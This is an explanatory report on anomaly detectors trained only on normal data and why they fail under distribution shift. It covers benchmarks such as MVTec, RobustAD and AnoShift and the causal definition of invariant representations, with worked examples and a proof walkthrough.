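# Invariant Representations for Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift

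## What does an anomaly detector learn from normal data, and what is a distribution shift?

In statistics and machine learning, anomaly detection means finding observations that differ from the rest, such as a fraudulent card payment, a cracked turbine blade or a speck of tumour on a slide of healthy tissue. Labelled examples are usually scarce because anomalies are rare, and anomalies vary so much that last year's frauds may be a poor guide to the next one. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe the usual solution, which is to fit a model to normal data and treat whatever deviates from the model as an anomaly. From here on, "anomaly detector" means a model of this kind, trained only on normal examples, that scores each new input by how far that input departs from them.

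Many of these detectors serve as alarms that monitor card payments, login attempts and company networks, or catch defective parts in factories. A distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution behind the training data and the one behind the data that the detector meets in use. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) call it a critical challenge for these detectors in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*.

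### From normal data to an alarm

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly in terms of probability. Normal data follow some distribution with density $p^+(x)$, and an anomaly is a point where that density is low, $p^+(x) \le \tau$ for some small $\tau$. This definition relies on the assumption that normal data are concentrated in a limited region of the input space, while anomalies may occur anywhere. Nobody knows $p^+$ for card payments or tissue slides, so a detector has to estimate it from examples or, more often, compute a score that ranks inputs in roughly the same order.

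Raw inputs are a poor basis for comparison because, pixel by pixel, a dog can be closer to a cat with similar fur than other cats are. Most recent detectors therefore first pass the input $X$ through an encoder, a neural network $f$ that turns it into a vector $Z = f(X)$, its representation. Many use an encoder from a network already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. The anomaly score then measures the distance between the encoded input and a description of encoded normal data, which *Renormaly* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) calls the normal reference. This reference may be a store of examples or something that a second network has learned.

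Turning scores into alarms requires a threshold. One way to choose it is to fix the share $\alpha$ of normal data that may be flagged by mistake, then set the threshold from the scores of normal examples. With a larger $\alpha$, the detector catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. That may be acceptable in medical diagnosis but not in monitoring, where a system that checks a million normal events a day would raise ten thousand false alarms at $\alpha = 0.01$. The chosen rate holds only as long as normal data keep coming from the distribution used to set the threshold.

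Researchers mostly avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two normal inputs score 1 and 3 and two anomalies score 2 and 5, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC does not depend on a threshold, it can miss shifts that make an old threshold unsuitable. If a new microscope adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and AUROC within the new hospital stay the same, but a threshold from the old hospital may now flag every slide.

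### Four families of detector

The most literal reference for normal data is a memory bank. In PatchCore, from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021), a fixed encoder turns each normal image into a grid of patch representations, which the detector stores. A new image gets the score of the patch that is farthest from its nearest stored neighbour. Storing every patch would take about 200,000 vectors for a product category with 200 to 300 images, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), so PatchCore keeps only a subset, chosen so that no discarded patch is far from a kept one.

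Reconstruction methods train a network, typically an autoencoder, to compress each normal input into a short code and rebuild the input from it. They keep no examples and use the reconstruction error as the anomaly score, in the hope that the network will rebuild anomalies badly. This often fails. Deng and Li (2022), in *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*, point out that deep networks can generalise well enough to restore anomalous regions too.

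Teacher-student methods train a student network on normal images alone to reproduce the features of a fixed, pretrained encoder, the teacher. The anomaly score is the difference between their features. When the two networks have similar architectures and receive the same image, the student sometimes matches the teacher on anomalies too. Deng and Li address this with reverse distillation, in which the student is a decoder that never receives the image. It reconstructs the teacher's features from a compressed version of them, and the narrow bottleneck tends to discard anomalous information.

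Contrastive fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained encoder on normal images by pulling together the representations of two altered copies of the same image and pushing apart those of different images. Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, found that standard contrastive training degraded the pretrained features. They fixed this by measuring angles from the centre of the normal data instead of from the origin. Their anomaly score again uses nearest neighbours, summing the cosine distances from a test image to its few closest training images.

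A memory bank stores its normal reference explicitly, while a reconstruction or teacher-student model encodes it in trained weights, where it is harder to inspect. Either way, the reference describes normal data as one particular set-up recorded them.

### Environments, relevant features and style

*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a bank's fraud detector. The bank trains the detector on its payments, most of which are made during business hours, and the detector learns to rely on the time of day. It then misses a fraud at noon and flags an honest payment made at night.

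They divide an input $X$ into two parts. The relevant features, $X_a$, determine whether the input is normal or anomalous. For a payment, these might be the payee and how well the amount fits the account's history. The environment influences the style features, $X_e$, such as the hour of the payment, but these features do not determine whether the input is anomalous. The environment, $E$, is the setting in which the data were collected, such as a customer base in the bank's case, or a hospital, camera set-up or year in others. The anomaly status, $W$, is 0 for a normal input and 1 for an anomalous one.

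The line between relevant features and style has to be chosen for each task, because the data do not determine it. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a freezing day, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Antarctic. Likewise, if a payment at 3 a.m. is suspicious because the customer never shops at night, the hour is a relevant feature, and a detector that ignores it will miss fraud.

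A domain shift is a change of environment. If the bank takes over a rival whose customers work night shifts, the hours, the devices and the mix of shops all change at once. Carvalho and colleagues use "covariate shift" to mean a change in style features alone, as when the payment system starts to stamp transactions in another time zone and noon becomes 8 p.m. They model both shifts as causal interventions, which set a variable from outside, and they expect domain shifts to be harder because the changes are usually broader.

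Elsewhere, "covariate shift" has a wider meaning. The standard definition, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits to Shimodaira's work of 2000, concerns an input $x$ and a label $y$. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) defines it as $p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x)$ while $p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$, so the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input does not. The change need not be one of style. A December rush of large purchases would qualify, and so would a wave of fraud, provided that any given payment kept the same probability of being fraudulent. The standard correction weights each training example by $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. This is little help to a detector whose training data contain no night payments, because there are no such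 examples to weight.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) classifies a surface defect on a factory part as a covariate shift, and the detector's job is to find it. This report instead follows Carvalho and colleagues, who use "covariate shift" for changes the detector should ignore.

### How the task differs from out-of-distribution detection

The survey by Yang and colleagues is mainly about out-of-distribution detection, a neighbouring field. Out-of-distribution detection usually starts from a classifier with several known classes, which has to reject inputs from any other class without losing accuracy on the known ones. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group, without distinguishing classes within it.

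The bigger difference for this report is how familiar things are treated under unfamiliar conditions. Yang and colleagues mention high-risk uses, such as medical image classification, in which the model should refuse any input that deviates from its training distribution. Such a model would be right to flag a healthy slide because it came from a new scanner, but here that would be an error, because a shifted normal input must still count as normal. The most similar setting in that field is the "full-spectrum" setting of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark in which a blurry picture of a dog must still count as a dog.

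In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) assume that the training data are all normal and come from a single source distribution, while test inputs, normal and anomalous, come from the source or from a shifted target. The score $s$ should satisfy $s(x_i) < s(x_j)$ whenever $x_i$ is normal and $x_j$ is anomalous, whichever distribution each came from. A high AUROC within each environment is therefore not enough, because a healthy slide from the new hospital must also score below a tumour from the old one.

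### Why normal data alone cannot settle it

Anomalies and harmless changes of conditions both depart from a detector's training data. Carvalho and colleagues describe both as shifted versions of the normal distribution. The detector should report anomalies and ignore harmless changes, but the training data do not show which is which.

At least two rules fit the bank's records. One flags payments at odd hours, and the other flags payments with an odd payee or sum. A known fraud at noon would count against the first rule, as would a night payment that the bank had confirmed as honest. The training set has neither, because it contains only normal payments from business hours. An ordinary classifier is trained on frauds as well as honest payments, so it has at least some chance of seeing such evidence. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*, Xu, Lin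 and colleagues (2025) describe the same error for networks whose connections change over time. A connection that should count as normal no longer fits the learned pattern, so the detector marks it as an anomaly.

The missing information has to come from outside a single environment's normal data. It might come from a second environment, with each example labeled by environment, or from a few normal examples from the new setting. If neither is available, a researcher can alter the training images in ways they consider harmless, thereby deciding by hand what counts as style.

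### Datasets

Research on the problem keeps returning to eight datasets, all but the last made of images.

- Camelyon17 consists of small patches from lymph-node slides from five hospitals, in a version prepared for *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real-world shifts; tumour tissue is the anomaly and the hospital is the environment.
- Waterbirds, by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, places photographs of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds; one kind of bird is normal and the background is style.
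- DiagViB-6, by Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021), in *DiagViB-6*, generates images of handwritten digits with independent control over shape, texture, hue, lightness, position and scale; one digit is normal.
- MVTec AD has 5,354 photographs of industrial objects and materials in 15 categories, taken under fairly constant conditions, so that researchers who want a shift have to add one.
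- PACS shows seven kinds of subject as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches; Cao, Zhu and Pang take one kind, such as elephants, as normal.
- AeBAD-S, from *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023), contains images of aero-engine blades, with a test set that differs from the training set in background, illumination and viewpoint.
- RobustAD records real objects under controlled changes in the conditions of photography.
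- Exathlon holds time series from repeated runs of data-processing jobs on a computer cluster, some of which its makers disturbed on purpose.

The normal class in Carvalho and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment must be land birds, not water birds as they write. They count 3,498 training images on land and 184 on water, but the Waterbirds training set of Sagawa and colleagues has only 56 water birds on land.

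## Why do detectors trained on normal data fail when conditions change, and by how much?

The bank's fraud detector made the two errors that are typical when conditions change. It flagged normal inputs because their style was new, and it missed anomalies because their style was familiar. Cao, Zhu and Pang say that image detectors make both errors because they treat the background of their training images as part of being normal.

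Comparing slides with a single normal reference can produce both false alarms and missed anomalies. Suppose an encoder turns each tissue slide into four numbers, the first two depending on the tissue and the last two on the stain. The normal reference is a healthy slide from the old hospital, encoded as (1, 0, 3, 0). A slide's anomaly score is one minus its cosine similarity to this reference. A tumour with the same stain, (0, 1, 3, 0), scores 0.1, whereas a healthy slide with the new hospital's stain, (1, 0, 0, 3), scores 0.9. The stain dominates because it accounts for nine tenths of each vector's squared length. A tumour from the new hospital, (0, 1, 0, 3), scores 1.0, so the detector still ranks the new hospital's slides correctly, but no single threshold separates healthy slides from tumours at both hospitals.

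### Why normal-only training invites shortcuts

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Carvalho and colleagues argue that anomaly detectors are especially prone to it because their training data is all normal, so every feature that recurs there is associated with being normal.

For example, in healthy slides from one hospital, the stain is as consistent as the shape of the cells.

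The stain may even count for more. Some detectors describe normal data by a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each feature $j$, and score an input by

$$s(x) = \sum_j \frac{(x_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

Suppose cell shape varies with $\sigma = 1$ among healthy slides and background brightness with $\sigma = 0.1$. A tumour that shifts cell shape by 3 adds $(3/1)^2 = 9$ to the score, while a new lamp that shifts brightness by 0.5 adds $(0.5/0.1)^2 = 25$. Careful data collection makes this worse, because a steadier lamp during training gives brightness a smaller $\sigma$, so replacing the lamp raises the score more.

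Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured the effect of such a shortcut on classifiers that must reject unfamiliar inputs, so their results are only indirect evidence about detectors trained on normal data. They trained a network to tell water birds from land birds and varied $r$, the share of each kind of bird shown on its usual background. At $r = 0.5$, the background gives no information about the kind of bird. They then tested the network on landscapes without birds, with the threshold set to accept 95% of bird pictures. The network wrongly accepted 60% of the landscapes at $r = 0.5$ and 74% at both 0.7 and 0.9. It classified about 94% of the empty water scenes as water birds.

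The figures for landscapes varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, so the rise from 60% to 74% is weak evidence on its own. The trend is clearer for pictures that share neither birds nor backgrounds with the training set. The network accepted 15% of a set of house-number photographs at $r = 0.5$, 26% at 0.7 and 44% at 0.9.

Ming and colleagues also replaced the classifier's confidence with a distance between representations, which is closer to what an anomaly detector computes. At $r = 0.7$, this cut wrong acceptances from 48% to under 1% for unrelated pictures, but only from 75% to 69% for the bird-free landscapes. Measuring distance therefore helps little when the anomaly shares its style with the training data.

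They also proved that a shortcut can survive training in several environments. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and in environment $e$ the style features $z_e$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ in every direction. If there are no more environments than style features, and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some direction $p$ satisfies $p^\top \mu_e / \sigma_e^2 = \beta$ in all of them. The combination $p^\top z_e$ then predicts the label by the same rule everywhere, although it contains nothing but style. Take an input whose relevant features favour neither class. With equally common classes, the classifier puts the probability of $y = 1$ at

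$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2\beta\, p^\top z_e)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, $p^\top z_e = 2.3$ is enough for 99% confidence. Two or three hospitals may therefore be too few to reveal a shortcut when slides differ in dozens of style features.

### A threshold can fail while AUROC stays high

Suppose a factory's detector assigns each part a score. Scores for good parts follow $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and scores for defective parts follow $N(3,1)$. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the good parts and 91% of the defective ones. The factory then installs a camera that raises every score by 2. Scores for good parts now follow $N(2,1)$, and 64% of them exceed the old threshold. If the factory inspects 1,000 good parts a day, daily false alarms would rise from about 50 to about 640.

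AUROC within the new set-up does not change, as with the microscope that added the same amount to every score. The difference between a random defective part's score and a random good part's score still has mean 3 and variance 2, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.98$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$. If a camera lowered every score by 2, AUROC would also stay the same, but the detector would miss more defective parts instead of flagging more good ones.

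| Set-up | Good parts flagged | Defects caught | AUROC within the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 5% | 91% | 0.98 |
| New camera, scores up by 2 | 64% | over 99.9% | 0.98 |
| New camera, scores down by 2 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.98 |

Computing AUROC on an equal mixture of parts from the old camera and the new camera that raises scores reveals some of the damage. AUROC falls to 0.93 because a defect seen by the old camera outscores a good part seen by the new one with probability only 0.76, but 0.93 would still look respectable in a results table. Moving the threshold to 3.645 would restore the original error rates, but the factory needs good parts photographed with the new camera to find that value.

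Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026) report a similar result on real sensor data in *CANDI*. They set each threshold so that a chosen share of normal validation data exceeded it, then measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of anomalies caught. On SWaT, a set of readings from a water-treatment testbed, a detector trained before the shift had an AUROC of 0.83 but an F1 of only 0.29. Their method, which adjusts the detector during use, raised AUROC to 0.89 and F1 to 0.75 at the strictest threshold. The ranking, which AUROC measures, improved only modestly, so much of the original failure was probably due to the threshold.

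No single validation share worked everywhere. Raising the share from 0.5% to 5% improved the unadjusted detector's F1 from 0.10 to 0.72 on one computer server but cut it from 0.38 to 0.09 on another. AUROC did not change on either server because raising the share left the detector's scores the same.

Most of the benchmarks below report AUROC within each shifted set of images, so a drop means that the shift has made the detector worse at ranking anomalous images above normal ones.

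### How much do image detectors lose?

In 2023 Cao, Zhu and Pang tested four detectors on shifted versions of four image datasets. Reverse distillation, Deng and Li's teacher-student method, was the strongest overall. The table shows its AUROC in per cent, where 50 is chance. The last column shows the margin above chance after the shift divided by the margin before it.

| Training images | Shifted test images | AUROC before | AUROC after | Margin kept |
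|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, grey handwritten digits | MNIST-M, the digits with coloured patches | 98.9 | 58.1 | 17% |
| PACS photographs | PACS sketches | 81.5 | 55.1 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | Added noise | 84.6 | 58.8 | 25% |
| MVTec AD, industrial products | Added noise | 98.6 | 90.1 | 83% |
| MVTec AD, industrial products | Blur | 98.6 | 98.9 | 101% |

The detector lost about five sixths of its advantage over chance on both digits and sketches. The drop was larger on digits, at 41 points against 26, because the detector was already weaker on PACS photographs.

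Anomalies in MVTec are mostly local flaws on an otherwise familiar object, and moderate noise leaves the object recognisable. In the digit and PACS benchmarks, by contrast, one class is normal and every other class is anomalous, so the detector has to recognise the normal class under the new conditions. MNIST-M adds colour to images that had none, and PACS sketches lack most of the colour and texture of photographs.

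Cao, Zhu and Pang also used weaker artificial corruptions for MVTec (level 3) than for CIFAR-10 (level 5). When they raised a contrast corruption on MVTec to levels 4 and 5, reverse distillation and two variants of it fell by about 30 to 35 points, compared with about 5 for GNL, the method they proposed. The detectors' apparent robustness on MVTec is therefore partly a result of the chosen level. The benchmark changes the objects, the type of anomaly and the strength of the shift together, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

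The size of the drop also depends on the detector. On MVTec, blur did not lower reverse distillation's score, but it lowered the score of f-AnoGAN, a method that learns to generate normal images, from 75.7 to 38.0. A detector that scores below 50 usually ranks a good part as more suspicious than a defective one.

Artificial corruptions may be a poor guide to what happens when someone moves a camera. Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025), in *Robust AD*, therefore photographed real objects under controlled changes of lighting, position, background and other conditions. Their benchmark, RobustAD, has 4,370 images of metal parts, circuit boards and piles of packets. They trained detectors on normal images from one set-up, then tested them in that set-up and in five or six others. The table shows AUROC in the original set-up and in the worst of the others. PaDiM fits a Gaussian distribution to the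 features at each position in the image.

| Product | PatchCore | Reverse distillation | PaDiM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal parts | 87.9 → 74.9 | 89.6 → 67.2 | 85.7 → 41.0 (scale) |
| Piles of packets | 100.0 → 51.2 | 93.0 → 50.3 | 98.8 → 47.7 |
| Circuit boards | 96.3 → 46.7 (shadows) | 99.7 → 48.0 (position) | 100.0 → 7.0 (white balance) |

When the background and box colour changed, all three detectors fell to chance level on the packets. On circuit boards, PaDiM's AUROC was only 7.0. A disturbance unrelated to defects would normally push AUROC towards 50, so this one must have raised the scores of good boards far more than those of defective ones. This could be because the good and defective boards also differed in other ways, such as the time of day when the camera recorded them.

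Pemula and colleagues summarise robustness with the metric Average Relative Drop. Its published values equal the mean loss in AUROC points over the changed set-ups, with any gain counted as zero. For PatchCore, the value was 4 points on metal parts, 26 on packets and 29 on circuit boards. But new lighting raised PatchCore's AUROC on metal parts from 87.9 to 96.6, perhaps because it made dents easier to see.

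PatchCore lost at most 2 points on artificially corrupted MVTec images, compared with 46 on circuit boards under new shadows. Both losses are in the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects what share of alarms are genuine at each level of detection. The products also differ between the two tests, but the gap supports the case for testing with real changes.

Detectors have improved since, mostly under familiar conditions. *Renormaly* compares several of them. Dinomaly, a reconstruction method from 2025, scores 99.7 on MVTec but 79.5 on AeBAD-S, the aero-engine blade dataset, and 73.4 on RobustAD. RAD, a memory-bank method from 2026, scores 99.6, 74.5 and 73.9 on the same three datasets. Part of the gap comes from harder products. But the averages for AeBAD-S and RobustAD include test images without any shift, which may raise the scores.

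Such averages also depend on the experimental settings. PatchCore averages 70.8 over 19 RobustAD set-ups in *Renormaly*, but 79.2 over the same set-ups in the results of Pemula and colleagues. The encoder also makes a large difference within a single comparison. In *Renormaly*, simple nearest-neighbour detectors lost an average of 20 points with the recent encoder DINOv3 and 41 with WideResNet-50, the older network that PatchCore uses by default. These averages cover only the RobustAD set-ups where each detector lost at least 5 points. The paper attributes most of these losses to an outdated normal reference, and little to missing information in the features.

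### Ten years of network traffic

Conditions also change over time. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from Kyoto-2006+, a dataset of network traffic recorded at Kyoto University from 2006 to 2015. The traffic went to 348 honeypots, decoy machines that request no connections of their own, so most of what reaches them is hostile. Dragoi and colleagues trained eleven detectors on data from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on other data from those years and on two later periods. Five of the detectors had the following AUROC scores, in per cent:

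| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region for the training data | 92.7 | 87.0 | 34.5 |
| Local outlier factor, which compares local densities | 91.5 | 79.3 | 35.0 |
| BERT, a small language model trained to fill in hidden fields | 84.5 | 86.1 | 28.2 |
| Autoencoder | 81.0 | 44.1 | 20.0 |
| COPOD, which looks for extreme feature values | 85.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 |

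In the last period, ten of the eleven detectors had an AUROC below 50, and COPOD was barely above it. Reversing the autoencoder's ranking would have given an AUROC of 80, so its scores still separated attacks from normal traffic, but tended to rate the normal traffic as more anomalous. Dragoi and colleagues found that normal traffic from 2014 and 2015 was far from the normal traffic of the training years, while the later attacks were close to that training traffic. Both of the errors described by Cao, Zhu and Pang therefore occurred together. One cause may be the rise in DNS traffic (look-ups of internet names) from 4% of the data in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

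The decline was also abrupt. Deep SVDD lost 6 points between the first two periods and 52 between the last two, so a test on the next few years' data would have given little warning of the later drop. However, honeypots are unusual machines, and attacks make up 89.5% of the dataset. Dragoi and colleagues kept each year's proportion of attacks when they drew the training split, so AnoShift may not strictly test detectors trained only on normal data.

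### Recent evidence from tables, domain names and time series

*DRIFT* (2026) followed three classifiers for detecting the domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. Classifiers trained on 2017 data missed a substantial portion of the malicious names from later years. Training on 2023 data gave low error rates at first, but these rose within one or two years. Because the classifiers learned from labelled malicious names, the results suggest that labels from one period do not protect a model against later changes. This case is somewhat different, though, because the attackers' methods changed.

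For tabular data, Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, attribute these failures to training sets that are too small and too uniform. A valid kind of record may look new because the training sample did not contain it. Their detector flags a fixed share of the test records, those with the highest anomaly scores. The number of alarms therefore stays constant, but each shifted normal record that is flagged can take the place of an anomaly, which is then missed. Huang and colleagues created the shifts in their 15 datasets artificially, so the datasets are better suited to comparing methods than to estimating how much performance detectors lose in practice.

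In time series, it is also often unclear which readings should count as normal. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) notes that conclusions about detectors can change with the dataset, the metric, the way researchers cut a series into windows, and the quality of the labels. If a benchmark labels a harmless drift as an anomaly, a detector that correctly ignores it will receive a lower score.

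## How does causal reasoning define an invariant representation?

An encoder that kept information about the tissue and discarded information about the stain would avoid both errors that detectors make when conditions change. To train one, researchers first have to define what it means for a representation not to depend on the hospital. Carvalho and colleagues take this definition from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed a variable instead of just observing it.

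### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow from cause to effect. For example, ice-cream sales and crime both rise in hot weather, so arrows run from temperature to sales and from temperature to crime, but not between sales and crime. Pearl points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow allows for one that may be zero.

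Each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention, written $do(S=s)$, replaces the equation for $S$ with the constant $s$ and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Suppose half of all days are hot. Sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cold ones, and crime is high on 60% of hot days and 20% of cold ones. Crime is then high on 52% of days with high sales but only 28% of days with low sales. If the city forced sales up or down, crime would still be high on 40% of days, because the weather would not change. A common cause such as temperature is called a confounder. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use the same two variables in *Causal Inference in Statistics* (2016) to separate causation from correlation.

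A rule called d-separation shows which variables must be independent in a given graph. A path is any chain of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable on the path where two arrowheads meet, as in $A \to C \leftarrow B$. A set $S$ of observed variables blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- the path contains a variable in $S$ that is not a collider;
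- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything it influences, directly or indirectly, is in $S$.

If $S$ blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given $S$. Sales and crime are independent given temperature because temperature is not a collider, so conditioning on it blocks the path between them. Conditioning on a collider opens a path instead, and can make independent variables dependent. In Pearl's example, two coin tosses are independent, but once a witness reports that at least one coin landed tails, learning that the first landed heads tells us that the second landed tails.

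### The graph for anomaly detection

Carvalho and colleagues draw a graph with five arrows connecting the environment $E$, anomaly status $W$, relevant features $X_a$, style features $X_e$ and representation $Z$. A second version adds a hidden confounder $U$.

| Arrow | What it could mean for tissue slides |
|---|---|
| $E \to X_e$ | The hospital's laboratory determines the stain |
| $W \to X_a$ | A tumour changes the shape of the cells |
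| $W \to X_e$ | Tumour tissue takes up the stain differently |
| $X_a \to Z$ and $X_e \to Z$ | The encoder computes the representation from the whole slide |
| $U \to E$ and $U \to W$ (second version only) | A patient's age affects both the choice of hospital and the risk of a tumour |

The most important assumption is that no arrow runs from $E$ to $X_a$. A hospital can change how healthy tissue looks on a slide, but not the tissue itself.

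The arrow from $W$ to $X_e$ is puzzling because Carvalho and colleagues also describe style as unaffected by anomaly status. Their proof includes the arrow, and keeping it is safer, since an arrow allows for influence without requiring it.

They then define invariance twice, once for each kind of shift. Invariance under domain shifts means that, for every set $A$ of representations and any two environments $e$ and $e'$,

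$$P(Z \in A \mid do(E=e)) = P(Z \in A \mid do(E=e')).$$

In other words, sending every patient to hospital $e$ would produce the same distribution of representations as sending them all to hospital $e'$. Invariance under covariate shifts makes the same demand of any two styles $x$ and $x'$:

$$P(Z \in A \mid do(X_e=x)) = P(Z \in A \mid do(X_e=x')).$$

Here the intervention gives every slide the same stain, healthy or not, and changing that stain must leave the distribution of $Z$ alone.

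Carvalho and colleagues call domain shifts the stronger kind, and the arrow from $W$ to $X_e$ makes this precise. Without that arrow, a hospital's stains are independent of the tissue. Covariate invariance then gives $Z$ the same distribution under every stain, so averaging over any hospital's stains yields that same distribution, and domain invariance follows. With the arrow, a hospital may stain healthy and diseased tissue differently, and this argument fails.

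### Why invariance is not enough

An encoder that maps every slide to zero is perfectly invariant and useless. Carvalho and colleagues give a less extreme example with points $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, where $x_3$ is the environment. A point is normal if $x_1 = x_2$ and both lie between 0 and 1, and all the training points have $x_3 = 0$. They compare three encoders:

$$f_1(x) = x_1, \qquad f_2(x) = (x_1, x_2), \qquad f_3(x) = (x_1, x_2, x_3).$$

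The first encoder is invariant, but it maps the normal point $(1,1,1)$ and the anomaly $(1,2,1)$ to the same number. The third keeps everything, including the environment. Only the second keeps what it needs and drops the rest. The difference shows up in a simple detector that scores a point by its distance from the nearest encoded training point:

| Encoder | Score of normal point $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ | Score of anomaly $(0.5, 0.8, 0)$ |
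|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.21 |
| $f_3$ | 1 | 0.21 |

With $f_3$, the normal point from the new environment looks almost five times as anomalous as the real anomaly.

Carvalho and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that $Z$ should contain as much information about $X$ as possible. They measure this by mutual information,

$$I(X;Z) = \iint p(x,z)\, \log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)} \, dx\, dz,$$

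which is zero when $X$ and $Z$ are independent and grows as each reveals more about the other. (The formula printed in their paper lacks the logarithm and the weight $p(x,z)$.) They argue that most current detectors already pursue this goal indirectly, because reconstruction and contrastive losses both reward representations that preserve the input.

However, mutual information measured on normal data is the same for $f_1$ and $f_2$. Suppose $x_1$ takes the eleven values 0, 0.1, ..., 1 with equal probability. In normal data $x_2$ repeats $x_1$, so both encoders preserve $\log_2 11 \approx 3.46$ bits. If the training data came equally from $x_3 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, $f_3$ would preserve 4.46 bits. Maximising information therefore favours keeping the environment. Requiring invariance as well excludes $f_3$, but leaves a tie between the encoder that can detect $(1,2,1)$ and the one that cannot.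 Breaking the tie requires something else, such as features from an encoder trained on other images.

### What invariance implies, and the proof

Nobody can send the same patients to every hospital, so Carvalho and colleagues look for a consequence of invariance that ordinary data can reveal. Their theorem has two cases. If an encoder learns invariant representations, then

$$Z \perp E \;\text{ without confounding}, \qquad Z \perp E \mid W \;\text{ if } W \text{ and } E \text{ are confounded},$$

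where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

The proof starts by assuming that $Z$ depends on $X_a$ alone, or in technical terms that $Z$ is $X_a$-measurable. Any event about $Z$ is then also an event about $X_a$: for every set $A$ of representations there is a set $C_A$ of relevant features such that $Z$ lies in $A$ exactly when $X_a$ lies in $C_A$. If $X_a$ and $E$ are independent, it follows that

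$$P(Z \in A, E \in B) = P(X_a \in C_A)\,P(E \in B) = P(Z \in A)\,P(E \in B).$$

The same steps work when every probability is conditional on $W$. The remaining step is to check every path between $X_a$ and $E$ to show that they are independent, or independent given $W$.

| Path | Without confounding, nothing observed | With confounding, $W$ observed |
|---|---|---|
| $X_a \leftarrow W \to X_e \leftarrow E$ | The collider $X_e$ blocks it | $W$ blocks it, and so does $X_e$ |
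| $X_a \to Z \leftarrow X_e \leftarrow E$ | The collider $Z$ blocks it | The collider $Z$ blocks it |
| $X_a \leftarrow W \leftarrow U \to E$ | Does not exist | $W$ blocks it |
| $X_a \to Z \leftarrow X_e \leftarrow W \leftarrow U \to E$ | Does not exist | $Z$ blocks it, and so does $W$ |

The published proof leaves out the last path, but the omission does no harm, since that path is blocked too.

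The third path is the reason for conditioning on $W$. Suppose 10% of slides at one hospital contain a tumour and 30% at another, and an ideal encoder outputs 1 for a tumour and 0 otherwise. Its outputs are distributed differently at the two hospitals even though it ignores the stain. Training that forced the two distributions to match would have to make the encoder worse at distinguishing tumours from healthy tissue. Among healthy slides alone, the ideal encoder outputs 0 at both hospitals, so the two distributions match.

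A detector's training data are all normal, so only the $W=0$ half of the conditional statement is open to testing. For every set $A$ and any two environments, it requires

$$P(Z \in A \mid E=e, W=0) = P(Z \in A \mid E=e', W=0).$$

This is partial distribution invariance, and partial conditional invariant regularisation (PCIR) penalises departures from it during training. The equality follows from the proof's assumption with or without confounding, because every path in the first graph also stays blocked when $W$ is observed. A hospital therefore does not need to know whether $W$ and $E$ are confounded before comparing its healthy slides with another hospital's. It does need to compare all of them, because if the encoder still depends on style, comparing only the slides that the detector has flagged means observing an effect of the collider $Z$, which can make tissue and hospital dependent.

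### From invariant prediction to counterfactual invariance

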